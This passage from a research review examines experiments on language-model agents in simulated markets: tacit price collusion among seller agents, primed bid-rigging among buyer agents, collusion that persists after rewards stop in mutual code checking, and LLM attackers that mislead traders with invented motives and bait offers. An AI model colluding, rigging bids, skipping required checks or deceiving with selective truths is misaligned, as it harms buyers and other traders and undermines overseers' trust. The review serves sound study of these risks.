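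|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | not within 1,000 |

Measured against the right benchmark, four sellers kept prices up about as well as two. Three sellers did best, and by the same formula their $2.00 is exactly what a single owner of all three firms would charge. Five sellers still priced at least 15% above the competitive level, although they seem almost competitive in the reported figures. The 15% is a minimum because the $1.51 is an average of the lowest price in each run's final round.

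Keppo and colleagues describe the last column as the time collusion takes to begin, but it is a loose measure of that. A run passed their test when all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds in a row. Two impatient agents who charged the competitive price also passed, after 159 rounds on average. In the run the paper shows for two patient agents, prices converged after round 76 and passed the test at round 176. The test also becomes harder to pass with each added seller, since even with five sellers, one price outside the 5% range is enough to fail it.

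The slowdown from 208 rounds to 542 is still large, and the lift is still smaller with five sellers than with three after the correction. The agents' stated reasoning suggests that the five sellers had trouble finding a common price. In markets with three sellers, the agents wrote of staying at $2.00 in line with their competitors, while in markets with five they wrote of being undercut and of a race to the bottom. Impatience probably isn't the reason, since by the simple formula a δ of 0.95 is enough for up to 20 sellers.

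Bidders show a similar pattern. In the repeated Dutch auctions in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, a platform posted payouts, and language-model agents that could not communicate decided when to accept. Small groups waited for payouts above the competitive level, some by being patient and others by converging on an obvious moment to accept. With more bidders, payouts returned to the competitive level. The platform pays the extra money in this case, so tacit collusion can harm platforms as well as shoppers.

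### Markets with models from different companies

In real markets, competing firms may buy their agents from different suppliers. Lee put four sellers in each market and ran them, with reasoning off or at the minimum setting, on the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. In some markets all four sellers used the same model, in others two sellers used one model and two used another, and in the rest each seller used a different model. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. Lee prompted the sellers to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or undercutting.

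Lee measures collusion by profit, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. (Lee's prices have no currency; dollars make them easier to compare with those of Keppo and colleagues.)

| Models in the market | Average price | Share of the gain from full collusion | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
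| Claude only | $1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini only | $2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | $1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT only | $2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 5 |

Profits in the GPT markets were low because prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, and those customers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel. A regulator who looked only at profits would have mistaken these markets for competitive ones.

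Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. Mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The choice of models mattered more. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped, so markets with a Gemini seller tended to settle at higher prices. Only the market with one seller from each model was clearly less collusive than the average for its component models. That result is borderline once Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures, and the effects of the individual pairs are not significant after the correction.

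The sellers who kept prices high rarely punished rivals for undercutting them. After round 30, Gemini sellers responded to being undercut by lowering their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Some of those undercuts were as small as a cent and may not have been worth answering. But a seller who dropped from the monopoly price to $1.50 while the others held theirs would have raised its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34. In the textbook model, fear of a price war prevents such cuts. In many of Lee's markets, prices seem to have stayed high because hardly any seller tried such a cut, which is close to what critics of the Q-learning experiments suspected. Four of the Gemini markets stayed at the opening price of $3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

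A rival can profit from this kind of inertia by charging slightly less. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. That six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers 87% of the gain from full collusion, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers, who had kept the price up. An investigator who looks for the firm that profited most from a high price may therefore identify one that didn't raise it.

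### Why the two studies disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, but Lee concludes that differences alone do not. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "differences". Keppo and colleagues mainly varied the agents' goals and the information they could see, while Lee kept both the same and varied the model. When Keppo and colleagues also varied the model, by pairing their usual one with a smaller 14-billion-parameter model, the lift was 21%, almost the same as for two equal agents. Lee also cites a less formal comparison in quantity-setting markets, in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs from the same provider.

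The exception is a pairing of a language model with a Q-learning program. Their prices never passed the closeness test, and they ended only 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above it when the program was still learning. GPT-5 nano had a similar effect in Lee's markets, where only 11 of 100 runs that included it settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it. A market seems less likely to settle when one seller keeps changing its price, whether that seller is a different kind of program or another language model.

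The two studies also differ on how easily four sellers collude. In Lee's markets, four Claude sellers settled on a price near the monopoly level within 10 to 15 rounds. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, four sellers needed hundreds of rounds to reach $1.63. The choice of model can explain much of this difference. Lee's DeepSeek sellers, which were the most similar to the agents that Keppo and colleagues used, averaged $1.51 and reached only a quarter of the gain from full collusion. A study that used Claude might have found that collusion among four sellers was robust. This is a guess, because the two studies used different DeepSeek models and different prompts.

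Other tests also show large differences between models. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) covers nine model families in two-seller markets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in more than 98% of rounds, while the open-source models mostly clustered below it. Under one of the two prompts, Llama 3.1 8B sold below cost most of the time in most runs. A result for one model is therefore a poor basis for claiming that language models in general collude, or for a rule about all of them.

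### Prompts that rewrite themselves

The wording of the prompt also affects the prices that agents set. The first experiment with language models in this kind of market, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, compared two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the results: both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the one that stressed long-run profit than under the one that pointed out that lower prices can sell more units. The point about lower prices gave the agents no new information, so it probably changed what they focused on.

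If small changes in wording can move prices this much, software that searches for profitable wording might find collusive wording on its own. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this with two GPT-5.2 sellers that traded for 30 rounds in each of four simulated markets. Another model then read both sellers' records and revised the general instructions that both received. It repeated this three times. Tian forbade the model to include specific prices or to use the instructions as a secret channel.

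Total profit did not change significantly, but the sellers priced more steadily and shared the profit more evenly. After the third revision, each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level than at the start (p = 0.03), and the new instructions had similar effects in four markets that had not been used in the revisions. The second version of the instructions advised a seller to "ratchet" its price upwards when its competitor's price drifted up, and to keep a stable gap between the two. A compliance officer would not recognise such advice as a pact, but if two sellers both follow it, their prices can rise together.

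The evidence for collusion is mixed, though. The final version recommended being clearly cheaper than the leading seller. That is ordinary competitive advice, and two sellers can't both follow it for long without driving the price down. The design also favoured coordination, because a single optimiser saw both sellers' private records, tried to raise their combined profit and gave them the same instructions. This resembles two competitors buying their pricing from one supplier. Firms that each tuned a prompt for their own profit might end up closer to a price war.

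## How coalitions of agents form and how long they last

In the pricing experiments, the researchers chose the sellers and kept them the same throughout. In an open market, agents can choose and drop partners, and a firm that catches its agent colluding can replace it or change what the agent is rewarded for. A coalition that can survive such changes is harder to break up.

### When a grouping is stable

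Game theorists model the choice of partners as a hedonic game. Each agent ranks the groups it could belong to by who is in them, regardless of how the other agents group themselves. The outcome places every agent in exactly one group, possibly a group of one.

Suppose the agents of three cafés can pool their coffee orders. A and B are next door to each other, and C is across town. The supplier charges 12 to deliver to one café, 2 more for a second stop next door and 10 more for the trip across town. Cafés that share a delivery split the charge equally. A and B together would pay 14, or 7 each instead of 12, so each would save 5. If A or B shared with C instead, the pair would pay 22 and save 1 each. All three together would pay 24 and save 4 each.

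| Grouping | A saves | B saves | C saves | Who would want to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any café would join any other |
| A with C, B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | B would join them |
| A with B, C alone | 5 | 5 | 0 | C would join them |
| All three together | 4 | 4 | 4 | No café on its own, but A and B would leave together |

A grouping is Nash-stable if no agent would rather go alone or move to another existing group, whether or not that group would accept it. Only the group of three is Nash-stable. A grouping is core-stable if no set of agents could break away together and all do better. The group of three is not core-stable, because A and B could leave together and save 5 each instead of 4. The only core-stable grouping pairs A with B and leaves C alone, even though it saves 10 in total and the group of three saves 12.

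The more useful definition depends on whether a group can keep others out. A and B can refuse to share an order with C, so C's wish to join doesn't harm their arrangement. But two sellers who keep their prices high can't stop a third from matching their prices.

The cafés fit a hedonic game because each one's saving depends only on which others share its delivery. A price cartel fits less well because its members' profits also depend on sellers outside the cartel, who can undercut them, and a hedonic game doesn't account for outsiders.

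### What theory promises, and what the agents did

Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable grouping at all. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, give an example with a strong agent that is worth 0.85 alone and a weak one that is worth 0.25 alone. Together they produce 0.63 and get half each, about 0.32. The weak agent gains by joining and the strong one gains by leaving, so one of them always wants to move. (If the strong agent could refuse a partner, staying apart would be stable.)

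Their first theorem gives conditions under which a Nash-stable grouping must exist, and under which agents that move one at a time will reach it:

- For each agent, any two groups it could be in are worth either the same or at least δ apart.
- Every move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all the groups.
- Swapping a member for a more capable one never lowers a group's value.
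- Agents reliably pick the better of two groups when the values differ by more than ε, and ε is less than δ/2.

Each beneficial move raises the total, and the total can take only a finite number of values, so the moves must eventually stop. At that point, no agent can gain by moving. This proof relies mainly on the second condition, which the strong and weak agents violate because the weak agent's move raises its own share but cuts the total from 1.10 to 0.63.

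The fourth condition fails for every model that Guo and colleagues tested. They estimate δ at about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04, but it was between 0.14 and 0.22. They therefore prove a second result for agents that sometimes contradict themselves:

chance of a Nash-stable grouping ≥ p^K × q^(N−K) × γ

N is the number of comparisons the agents make, and K is the number of close ones. p is the chance that an agent answers a close comparison the same way each time, and q is the same chance for an easy comparison. γ is the chance that perfectly consistent agents would reach a stable grouping. With the measured values, this gives 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 35%.

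The experiment covered 2,400 episodes with six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models. The agents grouped themselves to answer questions that needed mathematics, facts and logic. When the prompt only asked each agent which group it preferred, 41.8% of episodes ended in a stable grouping. A prompt for general step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58.4%, and one that guided the agents through skills, overlaps and the effort of coordinating raised it to 73.2%. In further tests with the last prompt, stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten, much as larger groups of sellers found it harder to settle on a price.

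The 73.2% is above the 35% bound, but this is a weak test of the theory because the bound uses a γ of 0.90, which came from the experiment itself. The theorem guarantees a γ of only about 0.38, which would lower the bound to 14%.

A more serious problem is that Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they would rather move. The stability figure therefore measures how often the agents said they would rather stay, not whether staying was good for them. By the paper's own formula for a group's value, each of the six agents in the experiment scores more than 0.50 alone and less than 0.20 in any group. The only Nash-stable grouping should have been six agents on their own, yet the groups had 2.1 members on average. In the paper's worked example with three agents, each likewise scores higher alone (between 0.30 and 0.34) than in a pair (at most 0.12) or a group of three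 (0.02).

That is still relevant to collusion. The researchers found that a coalition's stability very closely tracked how consistent its agents' answers were, and a coalition of consistent agents can hold together even if its members would do better apart. Some of Lee's Gemini sellers similarly stuck to an opening price that left them all worse off than competition would have.

### Buyers who agree not to outbid each other

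*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) included a vehicle market in which buyers' agents could form a coalition against a seller, whereas Guo and colleagues' agents had no seller to exploit. Each agent in the vehicle market ran in its own isolated container, with private documents and instructions from its own principal, and could reach the others only by message. In one version, the researchers primed the buyers to collude. One buyer's agent cited a "charter" under which the buyers should compare notes and choose one of them to close the deal.

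In the run that the study quotes, two of the four buyers went along with this and formed the two-buyer bloc from the earlier example. Jules, an agent running in OpenAI's Codex, asked Omar, an agent running in Cursor, to hold its counter-offer so that the seller, Theo, would not see two offers from their circle. Jules had already proposed $35,000 and would release the car to Omar if Theo's lowest price was above the limit of Jules's principal. Omar agreed.

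The other two buyers refused. Mira, on Claude Opus, was willing to share what its principal wanted in a car, but not his price ceiling or Theo's quotes, and would not hold off while Jules closed a deal. It called the plan "bid rigging and market allocation" and told Jules to expect competition. Sana, on Claude Sonnet, said it would negotiate with the dealer directly. A judge model gave the Opus and Sonnet buyers collusion scores of 1 and the Codex and Cursor buyers scores of 9.

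Shekkizhar and colleagues report that, with every seller they tried, some models colluded in almost every market when primed, others consistently refused, and none colluded without the prime. "Almost every" is hard to turn into a rate because the study gives no separate count for the vehicle market, which is a small part of its more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. The Claude models ran only in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the others ran in Codex or Cursor, so the difference between models may come partly from the software and its built-in instructions.

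The scores also don't measure whether Theo lost money. The judge rated the buyers' behavior, and across the market scenarios the seller's share of the gains varied independently of the buyers' collusion. Two buyers who refuse to collude can also undo much of the damage by outbidding the pair who do, and hedonic games leave out this kind of influence from outside the coalition.

The refusals are encouraging, but they may not carry over to other settings. Opus 5, the Opus model used in the study, proposed or joined cartels in Andon Labs' vending simulation without being primed. One possible reason for the difference is that Jules's message laid out the whole scheme at once and was easy to recognise as bid-rigging, while a model in the vending games could drift towards coordination over a simulated year. The two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure of this explanation.

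Agents also coordinated without permission outside simulations in 2026, including when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson describes the attack in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

### When the reward for colluding stops

Once agents have begun to collude, the obvious remedy is to remove the incentive. Cahyono (2026) tested this and several other remedies in *Sticky Collusion*, using pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The agents did not trade, so the study is evidence about how a shared habit of rule-breaking persists, and only indirectly about cartels.

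Two agents, Alice and Bob, each looked for bugs in a different piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's result. An agent could accept under the rule only after reading the other's complete log. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent could send only two messages of at most 200 characters, so neither could share its complete log and the rule required both to reject. But an agent earned 10 points if its verdict on the other's work was right and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own work was right. Since the work was usually correct, agents that accepted each other's results earned more.

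Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted, and saved each pair's history the second time this happened. Cahyono could then continue each history under different conditions and compare the results from the same starting point. The study used 15 histories for each of three models and 1,325 runs in total. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

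| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

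Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to sustain it. Deleting the instruction to maximise reward from GPT-6-Luna's prompt also made no difference (59% without it, 56% with it). But the result for that model depended on the task. In a small follow-up with database searches, telling the agents that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25.

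These agents lost nothing by carrying on, because without rewards, accepting and rejecting both paid zero. But a seller that keeps its price high after others cut theirs loses customers, so agents with money at stake might give up sooner.

The penalty was too small to make collusion unprofitable. Two agents that accepted each other's correct work each earned 20 points before the penalty and 10 after it, but nothing if they both went back to rejecting. The results therefore don't show what a penalty larger than the gain would have done, which matters for enforced sanctions in markets. The audit message, which named the violation, had a clear effect on GPT-6-Luna and a much smaller one on the other two models.

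### Replacing one of the colluders

A firm might instead replace the agent it caught. Cahyono did this by wiping one agent's memory and keeping its name. With the reward stopped, the wiped agent never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded again. But its partner still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner left the rate at 73%.

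Replacing one agent worked much less well while the reward was still in place. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, while pairs of two new agents colluded in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. The new agent still had to learn that accepting was rewarded, but its partner was already accepting, so the pair colluded as soon as the new agent accepted too. DeepSeek agents colluded in all 15 runs whether or not one of them had done so before.

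Collusion still returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model. It returned fastest with DeepSeek newcomers and slowest when GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were paired.

Earlier work found that collusion between Q-learning sellers broke down when they met a new rival, because each program had fitted its prices to the old one. The language models had instead learned that a summary is good enough evidence, a more general lesson that they could apply to any partner.

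### What the agents remember

After the reward had stopped, Cahyono deleted one of the memory's three parts, and collusion usually continued. Wiping both memories ended it in every history.

| Part removed from both memories | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons given with each verdict | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |

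No single deletion worked for all three models. An operator who tested a partial reset only on GPT-6-Luna might wrongly conclude that clearing the chat would also be enough for DeepSeek. With Gemini, the effect of clearing the chat depended on how the collusion had begun. Pairs that had openly agreed to accept each other's work still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, but pairs that had gradually begun colluding without an open agreement did so in only 11 of 50. The open agreements had probably left traces elsewhere in memory, such as in the reasons for past verdicts.

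A pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories limited how far back the agents could remember. With only the last two episodes in memory, collusion stopped at once. With the last five, it continued in 24% of the first five episodes, then disappeared as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With the full history, it stayed at 72% for all ten episodes. For this model at least, remembering past rewards seems to sustain collusion, and recent practice without a reward is not enough. Agents that summarise their past instead of keeping a full transcript may behave differently.

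### Repairing the cause, and the trouble with markets

The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the message limit, told the agents that complete logs now fitted, and planted faults in Bob's work. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. Once complete logs fitted, the colluders read them without a penalty or a monitor.

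This suggests the agents were not very committed to protecting each other. In another pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and warned that the partner would lose points if it hadn't. None of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie. Cahyono considers the original rule-breaking a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and sees only its persistence as the problem.

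A cartel is harder to fix because it forms to earn the extra profit from a high price, and raising a message limit does not remove that profit. In other respects a cartel should be easier to break, because each member can gain by undercutting the rest. An agent in the checking game gained nothing by rejecting good work while its partner kept accepting. The main comparisons also used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, which favours finding that collusion persists.

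Cahyono tried two markets with GPT-6-Luna, but neither gave a usable test of replacing agents, because fresh agents did not start from competitive prices. In a two-seller pricing game, three of five markets reached collusive prices. Prices stayed there in all 30 later periods when both sellers were kept, and in 9 of 30 when one was replaced. The new sellers opened above the monopoly price, so replacement left buyers worse off than before.

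The other pilot used the double auction of Agrawal and colleagues, which included chat between sellers and pressure from the chief executive. After the first 20 rounds, Cahyono removed the pressure in some sessions, and in others also wiped the sellers' memories and chat. In every case the price stayed the same for the remaining ten rounds. The sellers with no memory had read the public record of past trades and matched the last price.

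## A simulated market with a public ledger under attack

A public record of past trades helped keep prices high in Cahyono's last pilot, but it can also protect honest traders by letting them check whether a stranger has kept its promises. In a simulation from July 2026, researchers gave a small society of agents such a record and compared seven ways of making trades safer. They then wrote six versions of an attack on the method that worked best.

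### Three goods and a reason to cheat

Eighteen agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods, and it lost 1 point of utility (a score of how well it was doing) for each unit it made. It gained nothing from consuming its own good and 3 points from consuming each unit of the other two. The market had no money, so agents bartered. A one-for-one swap left both sides 2 points better off, because each gained 3 points from the unit it received and had lost 1 making the unit it gave.

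An agent could also defect by accepting a trade, taking the other side's goods and handing over nothing. The defector gained 3 points and kept its own unit, while its partner lost the point it had spent. All stock spoiled at 20% per round, so an agent that waited for a trustworthy partner also lost some of its stock.

Agents could trade and exchange private messages only with their neighbours in a network, but they could broadcast to everyone. A public ledger listed past trades and showed who had defected. The researchers told every agent to pursue its own utility and said it owed the others nothing. Even "honest" agents were therefore free to cheat, since "honest" in this study means only that the researchers had not planted the agent as an attacker.

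In the first phase, the attackers were simple scripts that defected on every trade. The first 50 rounds had no attackers. Four joined in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight more in round 151, bringing them to 16 of the 34 agents.

### What each mechanism did for honest agents

The table gives the average honest agent's utility, added up over the rounds.

| Mechanism | How it works | Rounds 1–50, no attackers | Rounds 151–200, 16 attackers | All 200 rounds |
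|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that agents hand over to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop links to defectors and seek links to reputable partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | An outside regulator warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Baseline | Agents can only communicate | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Agents sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
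| Global reputation | Every agent sees the others' reputations | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | A victim pays a fee to file a complaint and may win compensation | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

For mediation, each agent proposed rules for the neutral program, and then all the agents voted on the proposals. The program could carry out a trade as agreed, split the difference, or cancel. The rules set which of these it did when both sides handed it the trade and which it did when only one side did. If both sides handed over the trade, neither could defect. The service was free, so an agent that meant to keep its word lost nothing by using it.

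Mediation was 29% above the baseline overall. It was already 13% ahead before the first attacker arrived, and it was 44% ahead in the last 50 rounds. The researchers interpret the rise from 359 to 407 as a sign that the market recovers under pressure. But every run added attackers on the same schedule, so some of the rise may come from agents getting better at trading.

Agents used the mediator for 58% of trades, and nobody defected in the rest. The researchers suggest that the mere availability of mediation deterred cheating. Agents may instead have used the mediator with partners they distrusted and traded directly with those they knew to be reliable.

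Honest agents did surprisingly well in the baseline, earning only 11% less than at the start even though nearly half the population cheated every time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found far less cooperation when six models played one-off games in which cheating pays. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the models achieved 7% of the gain from full cooperation. They achieved 59% when the same players met repeatedly and could see each other's past moves. The market's agents also met repeatedly and saw their history with each partner, so even the baseline had one of the better safeguards.

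A mediator that makes promises binding would be just as useful to a cartel, because two sellers who let it set their prices could no longer undercut each other. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could be used for collusion. The simulated market can't show this harm because it counts only the traders' utility and has no outside party.

### Fewer trades, and why contracts disappointed

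Agents completed 12,563 trades in the baseline, 8,330 with mediation and 2,717 with contracting. The baseline had about 50% more trades than mediation but produced less utility, although the researchers associate higher volume with higher utility. Dividing the honest agents' combined utility by the number of trades gives about 1.7 points per trade in the baseline, 3.4 with mediation and 7.5 with contracting. A fair one-for-one swap is worth 4 points to the pair, so many baseline trades were probably thefts and the contracted trades were probably larger.

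Under contracting, honest agents earned only 7% less than in the baseline, although volume fell enough to justify the researchers' description of a collapse. Most of the shortfall in earnings arose in the first 50 rounds, before any attackers were present, which suggests that the contracting procedure itself caused it. Every trade needed a proposal, a review, a signature and then delivery. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that fell due, one side broke 708.

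Tewolde and colleagues had found in *CoopEval* that contracting was the best mechanism, achieving 80% of the gain from full cooperation, compared with 70% for mediation. But "contract" meant something different in that study. The players voted on one contract that attached payments to each possible move, and once they had all accepted it, the payments followed automatically. In the market, a contract was a promise to deliver, which agents had to negotiate afresh for each deal and could break if they accepted the penalty. The market result is evidence against negotiating a contract for every small trade, but it provides little evidence about binding payments.

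The researchers' explanation for the two worst mechanisms is less convincing. They say that agents left the cost of sanctions to others and that the filing fee discouraged complaints. But if agents had ignored these options, their utility in the first 50 rounds should have been close to the baseline's 318, whereas it was 189 and 206 under the two mechanisms. Perhaps the agents did punish one another, which would have lowered utility because each point spent on a sanction destroys three more. The researchers ran each mechanism only once, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

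### Six attempts to wreck the market

In the second phase, the researchers kept mediation and replaced the scripted attackers with ones that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. Software still made these agents defect on every trade, but the model decided what they wrote to others and how they voted on the mediator's rules. Their votes can hardly have mattered, because the agents chose the rules in round 1 and the first attackers arrived in round 51. An attacker present from the start might have weakened the mediator itself, but this remains untested.

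After each version, the researchers revised the attackers' instructions in light of what had gone wrong.

| Version | Approach | Honest agents' utility, compared with scripted attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic sabotage | +14.0% |
| 2 | General false claims | −4.3% |
| 3 | False claims tied to real events in the ledger | −6.7% |
| 4 | Focus on the best-connected honest agents | −2.4% |
| 5 | Lies to both sides of a trading pair | −2.4% |
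| 6 | False motives attached to real trades, plus bait proposals | −13.3% |

The first two versions spread unsupported accusations and failed. The researchers attribute the failure to honest agents trusting the ledger over such claims. An agent told that a partner cheats can look up the partner's trades and see that it delivered. The attackers' own defections were also on the ledger for everyone to read.

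In the strongest version of the attack, an attacker told one honest agent about a real trade another had made and added a discreditable reason for it. The agent could confirm the trade in the ledger but could not check the reason. The attackers aimed these messages at pairs of well-connected honest agents, whose trade with each other was worth the most to the market. Between rounds 51 and 100, with only four attackers among 22 agents, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367 (28.5%).

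As bait, attackers proposed large trades on attractive terms that they did not intend to honour. An honest agent that prepared for one spent utility on making the goods. If the mediator then cancelled the trade, the agent kept the goods, but a fifth of them spoiled by the next round and it had missed the chance to offer them to someone else. The proposals also took up space in the limited text a model can consider at once.

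Over 150 rounds, the attackers sent 1,099 of the divisive messages and 766 bait proposals. Because their numbers grew from 4 to 16, each attacker sent about one bait proposal every two rounds. At that low rate, a limit on the number of requests would have blocked few of them, and the harm came from how much each proposal tied up.

Version 6 changed both the messages and the proposals, so it's unclear how much of the 13.3% came from each. Version 5 had already tried to set trading partners against each other and achieved little. This may mean that the bait caused much of version 6's effect, or that version 5's lies were too easy to check.

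The crudest attack, in the first row of the table, raised honest agents' utility by 14%, while the best attack lowered it by 13.3%. The researchers suggest that the crudest attackers acted as extra trading partners, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that they always defect. Each version was run only once, so the 14% increase could be noise, and so could part of the 13.3% decrease. The differences among versions 2 to 5 are too small to interpret.

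### An accurate record can still mislead

The ledger was unaltered and its entries were correct in all of these attacks. In the strongest attack, those correct entries made the deception more believable, so a market operator has to consider more than whether the record is accurate.

| What the attacker does | What is false | What a look at the ledger reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Enters a trade that never took place | The record | Nothing, unless the ledger resists forgery |
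| Accuses a reliable trader of defecting | The accusation | The accused delivered |
| Cites a real trade and invents a motive | The motive | Only that the trade took place |
| Cites only the real trades that suit its case | Nothing | The trades it left out, if anyone looks |

The last row needs no lie. Suppose a seller made three sales at 95 and thirty at 65, and its agent tells a buyer only about the three at 95. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Unlike mere omission, it is a deliberate attempt to shape what the listener believes. They found that paltering is common in negotiations between people, who find it easier to justify than lying. The people they studied misled the person they were bargaining with, whereas the attackers in the simulated market tried to spoil a relationship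 between two others and added a false motive to the true fact.

True statements alone can also mislead language models. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, arranged true fragments of news into social-media posts that hinted at a rumour none of them established. Twelve of 14 models accepted such rumours more than 65% of the time. A majority vote among five agents didn't solve the problem, because the agents tended to make the same unsupported inference. Barter is very different from news rumours, so the percentages don't carry over, but checking each statement separately in a market would also miss unsupported conclusions suggested by true statements.

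Some tests of agents' honesty have that blind spot by design. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which evaluates how agents persuade and deceive one another, does not count selective quotation of true facts as a false assertion. This is reasonable for a grader that has to point to an untrue sentence, but it means an agent could mislead every buyer it met and still get a clean score on this measure.

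Better use of the ledger would help with some of this. When a trader is accused of favouring someone else, only the motive is impossible to check, though the researchers treat the whole claim that way. If the ledger records the terms of every trade, software can compare what the accused offered each partner and show the result beside the accusation. It could also show all 33 of the seller's prices next to the three the seller chose to mention.

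A stricter rule would discount any claim that no single entry supports. Hu and colleagues built a monitor on roughly this principle, and it improved the models' decisions. But it found direct support for only 39% of the non-rumour claims in their comparison group. In a market, such a rule would also discount many honest warnings, which often start as a suspicion about a pattern that no single trade proves.

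### How much of this would hold elsewhere

The researchers conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it, because honest agents' utility stayed above zero under the strongest attack. This is a weak test, since every mechanism in the first phase, including costly sanctions, passed it against the scripted attackers. The researchers' definition of robustness also requires a comparison with a market that has no mechanism and faces the same attack, but the second phase used only mediation. It is therefore unclear whether mediation or ordinary repeat business kept the market going under version 6.

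The attackers' instructions were also tuned only against mediation, so the 13.3% can't be used to rank the mechanisms. Network rewiring came second against the scripts, but it might do badly against planted suspicion, because an agent that believes the accusation can cut the link altogether. The 13.3% isn't an upper limit for mediation either, because it is the result of six attempts, and a seventh might have done more damage.

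All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, so the results for the bait may not hold for other models. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents choose among businesses such as restaurants, seeing 100 search results instead of 3 reduced customers' welfare by 4% with GPT-4o but by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Those were ordinary offers, not traps, but the difference suggests that some models would handle a lot of bait much better than DeepSeek-V3 and others much worse. With only 18 agents in the society, each could also get to know most of its partners. In a market of thousands, agents would depend far more on the ledger and on what others told them about it.

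The mediator's job was easier than it would be outside a simulation because it could swap both sides' goods simultaneously and at no cost, and everyone could trust it. A real mediator for second-hand bicycles would need an escrow account and some way to judge whether the latch was as described.

The attackers, however, were unusually easy to spot because they defected on every trade and aimed only to do damage. A trader seeking profit would more likely keep its word for months to build a good record, and only then start casting doubt on a rival's best supplier.

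## Fake trades, altered entries and audit trails

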